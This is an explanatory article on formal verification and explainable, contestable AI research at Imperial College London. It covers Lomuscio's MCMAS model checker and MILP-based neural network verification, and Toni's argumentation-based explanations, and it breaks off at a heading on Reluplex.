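# Neural network verification and explainable AI at Imperial College London

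## Two research groups at Imperial and the terms they use

Two research groups in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London use formal methods (logic and mathematical proof) to make artificial intelligence trustworthy. Alessio Lomuscio leads the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab, which tries to prove that AI systems behave as they should. Francesca Toni leads the Computational Logic and Argumentation group, which builds systems whose decisions people can inspect and dispute. Toni is also the founding leader of the Centre for Explainable AI, a looser network of Imperial researchers who study how to explain what AI systems do.

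If a bank used an AI system to decide on mortgages, Lomuscio might ask whether anyone can prove that, for a given applicant, rounding the figures on the form could never change the decision. Toni might ask whether a rejected applicant can find out what counted against her, show that part of it is wrong, and get a different decision. A system could do well on the first question and badly on the second, for example if it consistently rejected people for bad reasons. Both ideas appear in the name of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which Imperial shares with King's College London. In the centre's notice for a March 2025 event, *STAI CDT PhD Student Seminar Afternoon*, "safe" means that there are some guarantees of correct behaviour, and "trusted" means that an ordinary user's confidence in the system is well placed.

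### The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab

Lomuscio worked on logic before he turned to neural networks. According to the timeline on his website, he worked in the 1990s on formal logic for multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs or robots that act on their own and affect one another. His 1999 PhD was in epistemic logic, the logic of what each agent knows. In the 2000s he moved to model checking, which automatically tests a logical formula against every state that a model of a system can reach. The lab still distributes its model checker, MCMAS. He turned to robot swarms and other large systems in 2010, neural networks in 2015 and richer vision models in 2020. The timeline's heading for his work since 2025 is "multimodal and agentic AI", which includes models that handle images and text together and models that turn what a robot sees and reads into movement.

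A gap in verification methods motivated the 2015 turn to neural networks. Older methods worked on programs that people had written in a programming language. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) expected machine learning to become central to robots and automated decision-making, but found that, apart from a few exceptions, there were no methods for verifying such systems.

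Two awards in the spring of 2018 funded the new direction. One came from the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab's *SAIL (formerly VAS) group is awarded a grant for the DARPA* (2018) gives the goal as continual assurance of "learning-enabled cyber-physical systems", which are machines, such as self-driving cars, with some parts that are trained on data. (VAS stood for Verification of Autonomous Systems, the lab's earlier name.) The other award was a Royal Academy of Engineering Chair in Emerging Technologies. According to the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Alessio Lomuscio awarded RAEng fellowship* (2018), it runs for five years and is renewable for five more. Imperial College London's *Imperial academic receives Chair in Emerging Technologies* puts its value at £1.3 million over ten years, which covers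 both terms. Lomuscio still holds the chair, well past the first five years.

At the time of the award, Lomuscio planned to start with simple networks, then move on to large networks and recurrent ones, which carry a memory from one step to the next. By the end of the DARPA project in 2022, the lab had methods for both simple and recurrent networks, as the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Assured Autonomy* records, and had begun to verify networks together with the surroundings they act in. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the European Union have funded other projects, on robot swarms, secure AI assistants and the forecasting of complex events. The lab now says its work ranges from perception in autonomous machines to conversational assistants and agents that carry out business workflows. Lomuscio has also founded a company, Safe Intelligence, to sell verification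 methods.

### Toni's group and the Centre for Explainable AI

Toni formed the Computational Logic and Argumentation group in 2010. Its core subject, computational argumentation, dates from the early 1990s, when AI researchers were looking for ways to represent reasoning in which a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. An argumentation program stores a set of claims, records which of them attack or support others, and uses those relations to determine which claims to accept. The group also studies argument mining, the automatic detection of arguments in ordinary text, and applies both methods to explaining AI systems.

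The group's largest recent grant was for ADIX (Argumentation-based Deep Interactive eXplanations), which ran from October 2021 to September 2026. The European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research, gave €2.5 million, according to Brogan's *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible*. In the project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, the system explains an output, people question the explanation, and their answers refine later outputs. The bank JP Morgan and the Royal Academy of Engineering jointly funded a research chair with much the same aim from October 2020 to September 2025. Its first field of use was finance, and the Academy's *Professor Francesca Toni* mentions fighting money laundering and improving customers' investment decisions. A smaller follow-on grant from the European Research Council, CArLA (2025–2026), extends the ADIX methods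 to causal discovery, which means working out from data what causes what.

The Centre for Explainable AI, by contrast, seems to be more a meeting place for people with their own grants than a laboratory with a single programme. Imperial lists a surgeon, a professor of the mechanics of materials and a specialist in medical decision-making among its members, alongside Toni's computer scientists. Their projects have included asthma care and the influence of cancer-risk algorithms on doctors' judgement. The Centre's most regular activity is a seminar series, which it runs with Toni's group. *Explainable AI Seminars @ Imperial* lists nearly a hundred talks since March 2019, most with an audience of between ten and forty. Recent subjects reflect the field's shift towards large language models, and a talk by Murray Shanahan in March 2026 on whether such models can introspect drew more than seventy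 people. Gesina Schwalbe of Ulm University's talk on explanations that help to verify a network, scheduled for 22 October 2026, is about as close as the programme comes to Lomuscio's side of the department. Imperial also lists two other Centre events for 2026, a workshop on explainable AI and security alongside a larger conference on security and privacy, and a seminar on energy and critical infrastructure.

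### Neural networks and specifications

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(x, 0), which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. If x stands for the numbers coming in, W for the layer's weights and b for its constants, the layer computes

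ReLU(Wx + b),

and the whole network is one such layer after another, usually with a final layer that leaves the ReLU out.

Suppose one unit in the bank's network computes 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1, with income and debt in tens of thousands of pounds. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, the sum is 4, and the unit passes on 4. If the debt is 3 instead, the sum is −2, and the unit passes on 0. Training adjusts the weights, which can number in the millions or far more, until the outputs fit a large set of past examples. Nobody writes down a rule such as "refuse people with too much debt", which is why the finished network is so hard to interpret.

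A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, "The microwave never runs with its door open" is a specification because anyone can tell whether a given run of the microwave breaks it. Formal verification uses an algorithm either to prove that the system meets the specification for every input or run the specification covers, or to find a case where it fails.

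For neural networks, writing the specification is often the harder part of verification. No one can write a formula that defines which patterns of pixels are pedestrians, which is largely why a network is needed. Imperial College London's *Neural network verification in search of the missing spec*, which describes a project under Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University, says that without a clear specification it is difficult to guarantee that a network has no bugs.

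Researchers often settle for a property that avoids the difficulty. Local robustness means that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given one. Take a photograph of a stop sign, and allow every pixel to become up to five per cent lighter or darker. The network is locally robust there if it gives the same answer for all the resulting pictures. In symbols, with x for the original picture and ε for the permitted change:

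for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

This property can be stated without defining a stop sign. However, it holds only around one photograph at a time, and a network that gives the same wrong answer for every version of that photograph would pass. It also covers only the changes specified in it, so a proof about five per cent changes in brightness offers no protection against someone putting stickers on the sign. *Interactive Explanations for Contestable AI* (Toni, 2024) includes, among its examples of AI going wrong, a tampered stop sign that a network read as a speed limit of 45.

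### Why testing is not enough

Developers usually check a network by running it on examples it has not seen before and counting its mistakes. Lomuscio and Maganti call such test sets "obviously incomplete". For example, a small grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If each can change by up to five brightness steps either way, it can take 11 values, so there are 11 to the power of 784 possible pictures, a number with 817 digits. Someone checking a billion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁶.

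Testers can use random sampling to show that failures are rare. If a million randomly chosen inputs all pass, then with 95 per cent confidence the failure rate is below about three in a million. At thirty frames a second, a car's camera system could still misread a frame every three hours or so. The estimate also assumes that the road will look like the test set, and it gives little assurance against an attacker who deliberately searches for failures.

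A verifier checks a whole region of inputs at once, much as school algebra shows that x² + 1 is positive for every x without trying any values. For example, according to Imperial's *I-X Research Presentations*, Lomuscio's methods can establish whether a vision model withstands infinitely many changes of lighting around a chosen image. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the difference between verification and testing as that between a certificate and a test score.

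The value of such a certificate depends on the verifier. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, though it may often fail to reach an answer. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. Completeness takes longer because the verifier must keep searching until it either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines verifiers this way, with three possible answers: proved, refuted by a particular input, or inconclusive. A complete verifier never returns "inconclusive".

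When a verifier can't reach an answer, the cause is usually a rough calculation. Suppose the bank's network approves any applicant who scores above 0, and one applicant's true score lies between 1 and 3 however the numbers on her form are rounded. A fast verifier may establish only that her score lies between −1 and 5. That range is correct, but it includes scores below 0 that she can never get, so the verifier can't prove that she will always be approved. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the verifiers that scale best as working this way, sound but incomplete. Lomuscio's lab has also built slower verifiers, including Venus, which is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

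Even a complete verifier checks only the specification it is given. Lomuscio told Silverman, in *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, that the aim was "complete confidence that safety critical systems will perform correctly in all scenarios". That is a reasonable ambition, but the results he has since presented are narrower and hold in the neighbourhood of selected inputs.

### Faithful explanations and contestability

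A faithful explanation reflects how the system actually computed its output. An explanation can be believable without being faithful, as when a friend who overslept blames the traffic for being late. The excuse is believable because there often is traffic, and a listener who knows only when the friend set off and arrived can't tell that it is false.

Explanations of AI systems can go wrong for the same reason. In a town where everyone in two postcodes earns less than £25,000 and nobody elsewhere does, a network that refuses mortgages by postcode and one that refuses them by income would make identical decisions on every past applicant. Anyone who builds an explanation from those records alone could plausibly tell applicants "your income was too low" in both cases. That explanation is false for the postcode network, which would refuse the same applicant again even if her pay rose to £40,000.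 Trying invented applicants would separate the two networks, but, as with testing, only if somebody thinks of the right ones to try.

It is harder to say how common this is in practice. Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) say in *Deep Argumentative Explanations* that most explanation methods give little insight into how a neural network functions, and the ADIX proposal also criticises "shallow, static explanations". Both texts come from Toni's group and introduce its own alternative, so they are better read as the group's view of the problem than as evidence of how common it is.

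Toni also wants people to be able to act on an explanation. A system is contestable if a person can dispute part of its reasoning and thereby change its output in a predictable way. Silverman describes an example, the film recommender from Toni's group, which treats information about a viewer as arguments for and against each film. A viewer might like the director of *Catch Me If You Can* but have rated other dramas poorly. If the program recommends the film mainly because of the director, she can reply that she doesn't care about directors, and they will then count for less in all her later recommendations. This works only because the explanation is faithful. If the program had relied on something else, her objection would have changed nothing, or changed something she did not expect.

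Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that guidelines and laws already call for contestability, but most AI research neglects it. Toni (2024) cites the OECD's guidelines and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and sees the design of current systems as the obstacle. Most systems are static, in that they take an input, return an answer and stop. Contesting a decision requires a back-and-forth in which the system can revise its conclusion.

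### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind today's leading chat assistants. Because AI models keep improving, a frontier model from a few years ago may be unremarkable now.

Frontier models are much larger than the networks on which Lomuscio's methods began. The controller that he and Maganti verified in 2017 balances a pole on a cart and has 48 ReLU units, and they reported that their technique could easily handle more than 500. A frontier model has many billions of weights. It is also unclear what "within a stated distance" should mean for a question in English, where one small word can reverse the meaning. Toni's question gets harder too, because the bank's network gives only a yes or no, while a chat assistant will give fluent reasons for almost any answer, and their fluency is no evidence that they are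 faithful.

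## Checking what agents know: epistemic logic and the MCMAS model checker

In the multi-agent systems that Lomuscio first worked on, each agent (a program or robot) sees only part of what is going on, so many of the requirements are about what agents know. After an anonymous payment, nobody should be able to work out who paid, and if a robot submarine's battery runs low, its control computer needs to find out. Ordinary model checkers can test statements about what happens over time, such as "the doors never open while the train is moving", but their languages have no symbol for what an agent knows. The lab's model checker, MCMAS, adds one. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) gives the fullest account of the tool, whose first version came out in 2003.

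### Interpreted systems

The kind of model that MCMAS checks is an interpreted system. According to Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, several computer scientists arrived at the idea independently. An interpreted system describes each agent by four things:

- its local states, which are the possible contents of its memory
- the actions it can take
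- a protocol, which gives the actions it may take in each local state
- an evolution rule, which gives its next local state from its current one and the actions that all the agents have just taken

An extra agent, the environment, represents everything else, such as an unreliable radio link. A global state is a snapshot of the whole system, with one local state for each agent and one for the environment. All the agents act at the same time, and their evolution rules then determine the next global state. A global state is reachable if the system can get to it from a starting state.

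The standard small example is the bit-transmission problem. A sender wants to get one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages but never alters them. The sender keeps sending the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver does nothing until the bit arrives, and from then on it keeps sending acknowledgements. Leaving out the channel's own state, which neither agent's memory records, the system has six reachable states:

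| Row | Sender's bit | Has the sender got an acknowledgement? | Receiver holds | Does the receiver know that the bit is 0? | Does the sender know that the receiver knows this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | nothing | no | no |
| 2 | 0 | no | 0 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | 0 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1 | no | nothing | no | no |
| 5 | 1 | no | 1 | no | no |
| 6 | 1 | yes | 1 | no | no |

The sender has four local states and the receiver has three, which makes twelve combinations, but half of them are impossible. For example, the receiver can't hold a 1 when the sender's bit is 0.

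### Knowledge, time and strategy

The last two columns depend on a definition of knowledge. An agent knows something if it is true in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent. More exactly:

K(i, p) holds in a state g if p holds in every reachable state where agent i has the same local state as in g.

In row 2 the bit has arrived and the receiver holds a 0, but no acknowledgement has reached the sender. The only other state in which the receiver holds a 0 is row 3, where the bit is also 0, so the receiver knows the bit. The sender doesn't know this yet, because its memory is the same as in row 1, where nothing has arrived. Once the acknowledgement arrives (row 3), the sender's memory matches no other row, and it knows that the receiver knows the bit.

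K(i, p) means that agent i's memory, together with the rules of the system, is enough to rule out p being false, whether or not i does any reasoning. Agents therefore know every logical consequence of what they know, however hard it would be to work out. This describes people poorly, but it suits security engineers, who have to assume that an eavesdropper will deduce everything that can be deduced.

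Temporal operators describe what can happen later. AX p means that p will be true at the next step whatever happens, and AG p means that p will be true at every step of every possible run. EF p means that there is some run on which p becomes true, and A(p U q) means that on every run q becomes true at some point, with p true until then. Combined with knowledge, they give the main specification for the bit-transmission problem:

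AG((acknowledged and bit = 0) → K(sender, K(receiver, bit = 0))).

In words, whenever the bit is 0 and the sender has an acknowledgement, the sender knows that the receiver knows that the bit is 0.

Epistemic logic also has operators for groups. A group has distributed knowledge of whatever its members could work out by pooling their memories. If Ann knows that a meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, and Bob knows that it isn't on Monday, they have distributed knowledge that it is on Tuesday. Common knowledge of a fact p is much harder to get, because it requires that everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end.

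The sender and receiver never get common knowledge of the bit, even after an acknowledgement. In row 3 the receiver can't rule out row 2, because it never learns whether its acknowledgements arrive. In row 2 the sender can't rule out row 1, and in row 1 the receiver can't rule out row 4, where the bit is 1. Common knowledge that the bit is 0 would require it to be 0 in every row that such a chain reaches. Lomuscio and colleagues point out that this agrees with a general result in epistemic logic that agents can't gain common knowledge over a faulty channel.

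Finally, strategic operators describe what a group of agents can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F p means that group Γ has a strategy that will eventually make p true, whatever the other agents do. Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate this with the puzzle of General Tian Ji, who races three horses against the king's three. Each of the king's horses beats the general's horse of the same class, but the general knows that the king will race his from fastest to slowest. MCMAS can confirm that ⟨⟨Tian Ji⟩⟩F(win) is true and produce a run that shows how. The general loses the first race by entering his slowest horse against the king's fastest, then wins the other two with his fast and medium horses.

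An agent can't base its actions on facts it doesn't know. A burglar who doesn't know the code to a safe isn't able to open it in the ordinary sense, even though some series of key presses would. MCMAS has an option that requires each agent to do the same thing in all states that look the same to it. Without that option, the strategic operators have a weaker meaning, in which an agent counts as able to do something even if it would need a lucky guess. A later extension, described in *MCMAS-SLK* (2014), can also check for Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

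### How MCMAS computes an answer

The user writes the model in ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language). An ISPL file gives each agent's variables, actions, protocol and evolution rule, followed by the starting states and the formulas to check. It can also include fairness conditions, which exclude unrealistic runs. In the bit-transmission model, for example, the channel could otherwise lose every message, so Lomuscio and colleagues add the condition that it must work in both directions from time to time.

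MCMAS first finds the reachable states. It takes the starting states, adds every state one step away, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. In the example, it starts with rows 1 and 4, adds rows 2 and 5, then adds rows 3 and 6 and stops. The final set is called a fixed point because another round would leave it unchanged.

MCMAS then works through the formula from the inside out, computing the set of states where each part is true. *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking* (Raimondi and Lomuscio, 2005) sets out the steps. For "p and q", the program takes the overlap of the sets for p and q. For K(i, p), it takes the states where p is false, adds every state that looks the same to i as one of those, and keeps all the other states.

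To find where "the receiver knows that the bit is 0" holds, MCMAS starts from rows 4, 5 and 6, where the bit isn't 0. It adds row 1, which looks the same to the receiver as row 4, and this leaves rows 2 and 3. For "the sender knows that the receiver knows", it starts from rows 1, 4, 5 and 6, where the receiver doesn't know. It adds row 2, which looks the same to the sender as row 1, and this leaves only row 3. Row 3 is also the only row with a 0 and an acknowledgement, so the specification is true.

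Some operators need several rounds. For AG p, the program can start with the states where p is true, remove any that could lead in one step to a state outside the set, and repeat until there are no more to remove. The program handles common knowledge in much the same way, except that it removes states that some agent could confuse with a state outside the set. When a formula is false, MCMAS can usually produce a counterexample, which helps an engineer find the mistake.

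A realistic system may have billions of states, so MCMAS avoids listing them. It gives each state a binary code and stores a set of states as a binary decision diagram (BDD). A BDD is like a flow chart that tests one digit of a code at a time to decide whether the state is in the set. Suppose a set contains every three-digit code that starts with 0, and also the code 100. A full tree of tests for this set has 15 nodes, counting the answers at the bottom. But if the first digit is 0, the answer is yes whatever the other digits are. Removing unnecessary tests and merging identical branches leaves only five nodes. For a fixed order of digits, each set has exactly one fully reduced diagram, so MCMAS can tell that it has reached a fixed point by comparing two diagrams.

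The order of the digits can greatly affect how long MCMAS takes. When Lomuscio and colleagues ran the racing puzzle with forty horses, MCMAS finished in under four minutes with one order and hadn't finished after 24 hours with another. There is no quick way to find the best order, so MCMAS offers four starting orders and can reorder the digits as it runs.

### A receiver that sends false acknowledgements

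The proof about the sender assumes the receiver follows its protocol. *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's* (Raimondi and Lomuscio, 2004) considers two ways it might not. If the receiver sometimes fails to send an acknowledgement, the specification is still true. The sender may have to wait longer, but any acknowledgement it gets still proves the bit arrived.

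It is worse if the receiver may send an acknowledgement before it has received anything. This adds a reachable state in which the bit is 0, the sender has an acknowledgement and the receiver holds nothing. The sender cannot distinguish this state from row 3, so it no longer knows that the receiver knows the bit, even when the receiver has received it and behaved perfectly. The sender also stops sending once it has an acknowledgement, so the bit may never arrive.

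An engineer may still want to know what the sender can infer from an acknowledgement if the receiver is working correctly. In *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, Lomuscio and Sergot divide each agent's local states into correct and faulty ones, and define what one agent knows on the assumption that another is working correctly. To compute this knowledge, MCMAS leaves out the states where the other agent is faulty. This excludes the state with the false acknowledgement, so the sender knows, on that assumption, that the receiver knows the bit. Lomuscio and Sergot's 2002 paper *The bit transmission problem revisited* also studies procedures for recovering from such errors, and a controller that makes the agents keep to the protocol.

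### Benchmarks and a submarine

The usual benchmark for this kind of model checker is the dining cryptographers protocol. Some cryptographers have had dinner, and either one of them or their employer has paid. They want to find out whether it was one of them, without revealing which one. Each tosses a coin that only he and one neighbour can see, then announces whether the two coins he can see match. If he paid, he announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means one of them paid. The specification is that, with at least three cryptographers, one who didn't pay ends up knowing either that none of them paid, or that one of the others did but not which.

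Lomuscio and Penczek report that model checkers could handle eight or more cryptographers, with about 10³⁶ states. By 2015 MCMAS could handle 20 cryptographers in 0.7 seconds, while the rival checkers MCTK and MCK took 35 seconds and more than 13 hours. With 60, MCMAS took 14 seconds and neither rival finished within 24 hours. These figures come from the MCMAS developers' own tests on a single problem. The developers also compared MCMAS with NuSMV, a well-established checker for purely temporal specifications, and found the two broadly similar. With 100 cryptographers NuSMV was faster, taking about two minutes while MCMAS took about three, but with 250 only MCMAS finished.

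The developers and others have also used MCMAS on more practical systems. It confirmed known bugs in some authentication protocols and verified that others were correct. It also took only a few seconds to check a set of web services for buying software and hardware, which had about a million reachable states. The most ambitious application the group has described in detail is to Autosub6000, a robot submarine that surveys the seabed at depths of several thousand metres. The submarine has spent 24 hours under Arctic sea ice, out of communication range of its ship, where nobody could have rescued it.

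In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*, Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues modelled the submarine's design as 27 agents, including the mission controller, the battery monitor, the sea and a person watching from the ship. They added 13 faults, such as a low battery or a failure to avoid an obstacle, using an automatic method from Ezekiel and Lomuscio's *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*. With the submarine's engineers, they wrote 85 specifications. The model had about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ reachable states, and MCMAS checked all 85 in just under two hours on a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory.

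One specification that proved true was that if the battery is low and the submarine doesn't look faulty to the person on the ship, the mission always ends properly. Another was that when this happens, the mission controller knows that either the battery is low or obstacle avoidance has failed, but doesn't know which. A purely temporal model checker could confirm that the mission ends, but it couldn't directly express the second result, which would matter to anyone who wanted the submarine to respond differently to the two problems.

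The study is good evidence that the method can handle a real design. It is weaker evidence that the method finds dangerous mistakes, because the bugs Ezekiel and colleagues describe were in their own model of the submarine, and all the results they present in detail were reassuring.

### State explosion and swarms

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. A system with 20 yes-or-no variables can have about a million states, and one with 40 can have about a trillion. BDDs often offset this growth, but not always. MCMAS took 8 seconds to check a card game with 10 cards, nearly nine minutes with 12, and nearly five hours with 14. With 16, it ran out of time. Lomuscio and colleagues tested MCMAS on a well-known puzzle about 100 prisoners, but the largest version they report has 25 prisoners and took well over an hour and a half.

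Bounded model checking reduces the problem by looking only at runs up to a certain length and gradually raising that limit. This can quickly find a run that breaks a specification, but proving that there isn't one takes much longer. Another approach is abstraction, which merges states whose differences don't matter. For instance, a model of a submarine might record only whether it is too deep instead of its exact depth, which reduces endless possible values to two. The simplified model has to allow everything the original can do, so it may also allow things the original can't. A proof that nothing goes wrong in the simplified model also holds for the original, but an apparent failure may be a false alarm.

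The designer of a swarm of search-and-rescue robots may not know whether it will have fifty robots or five thousand, and a proof for fifty does not cover fifty-one. Kouvaros's doctoral thesis at Imperial, *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), addresses this problem. He and Lomuscio developed a solution based on finding a cut-off, a number of agents such that the result of checking a system of that size holds for every larger one. They present one such technique in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, and *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, also by them, covers specifications about knowledge as well as time.

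A simple case shows why a cut-off can exist. Suppose all the robots run the same program. A robot may switch on its light if it spots a survivor or sees another robot's light, and it never switches the light off again. Consider any two robots, Ann and Bob, in a swarm of a thousand. The other 998 can affect them only by showing at least one light, no matter how many. So a single robot, Carol, can stand in for all 998 by switching on her light when the first of them would have. She can always do this, because the first of them must have spotted a survivor or seen Ann's or Bob's light. Anything Ann and Bob might do in a swarm of a thousand, they might therefore also do in a swarm of three. If they do nothing forbidden in any run with three robots, they do nothing forbidden in any run with a thousand.

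The argument would fail if the robots counted lights, or if each had its own program. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016) acknowledge in *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind. They give cut-off procedures for three classes of system, which differ in how the agents interact with one another and with their environment. A listing of the lab's toolkit by the EU-Japan Centre, which promotes business between the EU and Japan, advertises guarantees about millions of agents from analysing two or three. Such guarantees are possible, but only for swarms that fit one of the three classes.

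Later work relaxes some of the restrictions. *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) combines cut-offs with abstraction, so that both the number of agents and the values in their memories can be unlimited. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, covers systems that agents can join and leave at runtime. The lab distributes experimental versions of MCMAS for unbounded systems and for open ones.

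### Where the models come from

To check real agents this way, somebody first has to write an interpreted system that models them. This is slow, and if the model leaves out something important, a proof about it may have little bearing on the real system.

The lab has responded by generating models from files that engineers already have. Its researchers and their partners have built compilers that translate web services and security protocols from their standard description languages into ISPL. The submarine's model came from about 15,000 lines in Simulink, a program for designing and simulating machines. When the team corrected that model, it could add the same faults and check the same specifications again without rewriting them.

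This is a good answer for systems that people have designed in detail, though it doesn't remove the problem entirely. The compiler could translate only a simplified version of the submarine, with continuous quantities reduced to a limited number of discrete states, and the team relied on simulations and the engineers' advice to make sure it was realistic. According to the EU-Japan Centre's listing, the toolkit's main limitation is that it has to be tailored to each application. The answer doesn't work at all for neural agents, whose actions come from a trained network, because nobody has written down a protocol for a compiler to translate.

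## Exact verification of a neural network by integer programming

A trained network's weights describe exactly what it computes. In 2017 Lomuscio and Maganti turned those weights into linear constraints, expressed the question they wanted to answer as a few more, and gave them all to a commercial solver.

The question must be one of reachability, meaning whether any input in one set can lead the network to produce an output in another. To check a specification, one asks whether the network can produce an output that violates it. Both sets must be describable by linear constraints, such as "income between 3.9 and 4.1" or "score below 0".

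### Four constraints for each unit

The weighted sum that goes into a unit is already linear. The difficulty is the ReLU, which follows one straight line below zero and a different one above it. Lomuscio and Maganti give each unit a switch, d, which must be either 0 or 1. If s is the weighted sum (including the constant), h is the unit's output and M is some very large number, the constraints are:

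- h ≥ s
- h ≤ s + M × d
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ M × (1 − d)

When d is 0, the first two constraints make h equal to s, and the third means s can't be negative, so the unit is on. When d is 1, the last two make h equal to 0, and the first means s can't be positive, so the unit is off. In both cases the remaining constraint has no effect if M is large enough.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solves linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti used the solver Gurobi. They proved that the network can reach the output set from the input set exactly when the program has a solution. If an input leads to the output set, running the network on it gives a value for every variable in the program. Conversely, any solution includes an input and the values the network would compute from it. So a solution contains an input that breaks the specification, and if there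 is no solution, the specification is true. With exact arithmetic, the method is sound and complete.

### A network with two units

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). The output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the specification is that y is at most 1.5. With M = 10, the constraints are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = h₁ + h₂, and four for each unit:

| First unit | Second unit |
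|---|---|
| h₁ ≥ x | h₂ ≥ −x |
| h₁ ≤ x + 10d₁ | h₂ ≤ −x + 10d₂ |
| h₁ ≥ 0 | h₂ ≥ 0 |
| h₁ ≤ 10(1 − d₁) | h₂ ≤ 10(1 − d₂) |

There are only four ways to set the two switches, so it is easy to find the largest possible y by hand:

| d₁ | d₂ | Units | Possible x | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | both on | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | first on, second off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | first off, second on | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
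| 1 | 1 | both off | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 1, so the specification holds.

Liu, Arnon and colleagues point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the method is sound and complete only if M is big enough. With M = 0.5 in this example, the constraints would have no solution for any x above 0.5 or below −0.5, and the solver would wrongly return 0.5 as the maximum of y.

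### A bug in the cart-pole controller

Lomuscio and Maganti's main test was the controller that balances a pole on a cart. Its inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. After three hidden layers of 16 units, it gives one score for pushing the cart left and another for pushing it right. The track runs from −2.4 to 2.4. They asked whether the score for pushing right always beats the other by a certain margin in four situations where right seems the correct choice:

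| Cart | Pole | Margin | Always true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| at rest in the centre | at rest, leaning 5° right | 100 | yes |
| within 0.5 of the centre, speed up to 0.2 | leaning 4° to 5° right, almost still | 100 | yes |
| at −2 or further left, speed up to 0.2 | leaning 1.5° to 2° right, turning slowly | 10 | yes |
| at −2 or further left, speed up to 0.4 | between 2° right and 1° left, still or turning slowly left | 10 | no |

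Running the network once would have answered the first question, which concerns a single state, but the others cover infinitely many states. For the fourth, Gurobi found a state in which the cart is at −2 and moving left, and the pole leans very slightly to the right. Lomuscio and Maganti report that the controller pushes the wrong way here, towards the end of the track. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that state.

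Each answer took less than a second. But each covers only a single push, so the answers don't show whether the pole stays up over many pushes.

### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A tiny mismatch between one layer and the next could make the solver reject a genuine solution, and a faulty network would then appear safe. Lomuscio and Maganti therefore allow each unit a small error ε, so that the first two constraints become h ≥ s − ε and h ≤ s + M × d + ε. The solver minimizes the sum of these errors, and they accept a solution only if the sum is at most 10⁻⁶ (or 10⁻⁴ when the inputs are zeros and ones).

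This makes false proofs less likely but doesn't rule them out. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, studied a different MILP verifier, MIPVerify. They found images around which it had wrongly certified a network as robust, and for each they produced a second image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. They argue that a verifier has to account for rounding both in its own calculations and in the software that runs the network, and that tuning parameters can't fix this. Jia and Rinard had to search for these borderline images, so the problem probably matters most when an attacker can choose the inputs.

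### Why large networks take so long

Two units have four on/off patterns, and n units have up to 2ⁿ. The cart-pole controller's 48 units have up to about 281 trillion. In practice, some units are on for every input in question, or off for every input, so they don't need a switch and don't add to the number of patterns.

No known method is fast in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for all ReLU networks would also give fast methods for many other problems for which none is known.

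MILP solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying most of the patterns. The solver first lets each switch take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a looser problem that it can solve quickly. The looser problem includes everything the network can do, so if it has no solution that breaks the specification, the specification holds. Otherwise the solver picks a switch, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and repeats the process on each branch. It can drop a branch as soon as the looser version of that branch has no such solution.

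The choice of M greatly affects how much the solver has to branch. In the two-unit example with M = 10, the looser problem allows y to be as high as 10 (with x at 0 and both switches at a half), so the solver has to branch. With M = 1, the smallest safe value, the looser problem allows y to be at most 1, and the solver can prove the specification without branching. Later tools replace M with separate limits for each unit, which they calculate in advance.

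### Reluplex

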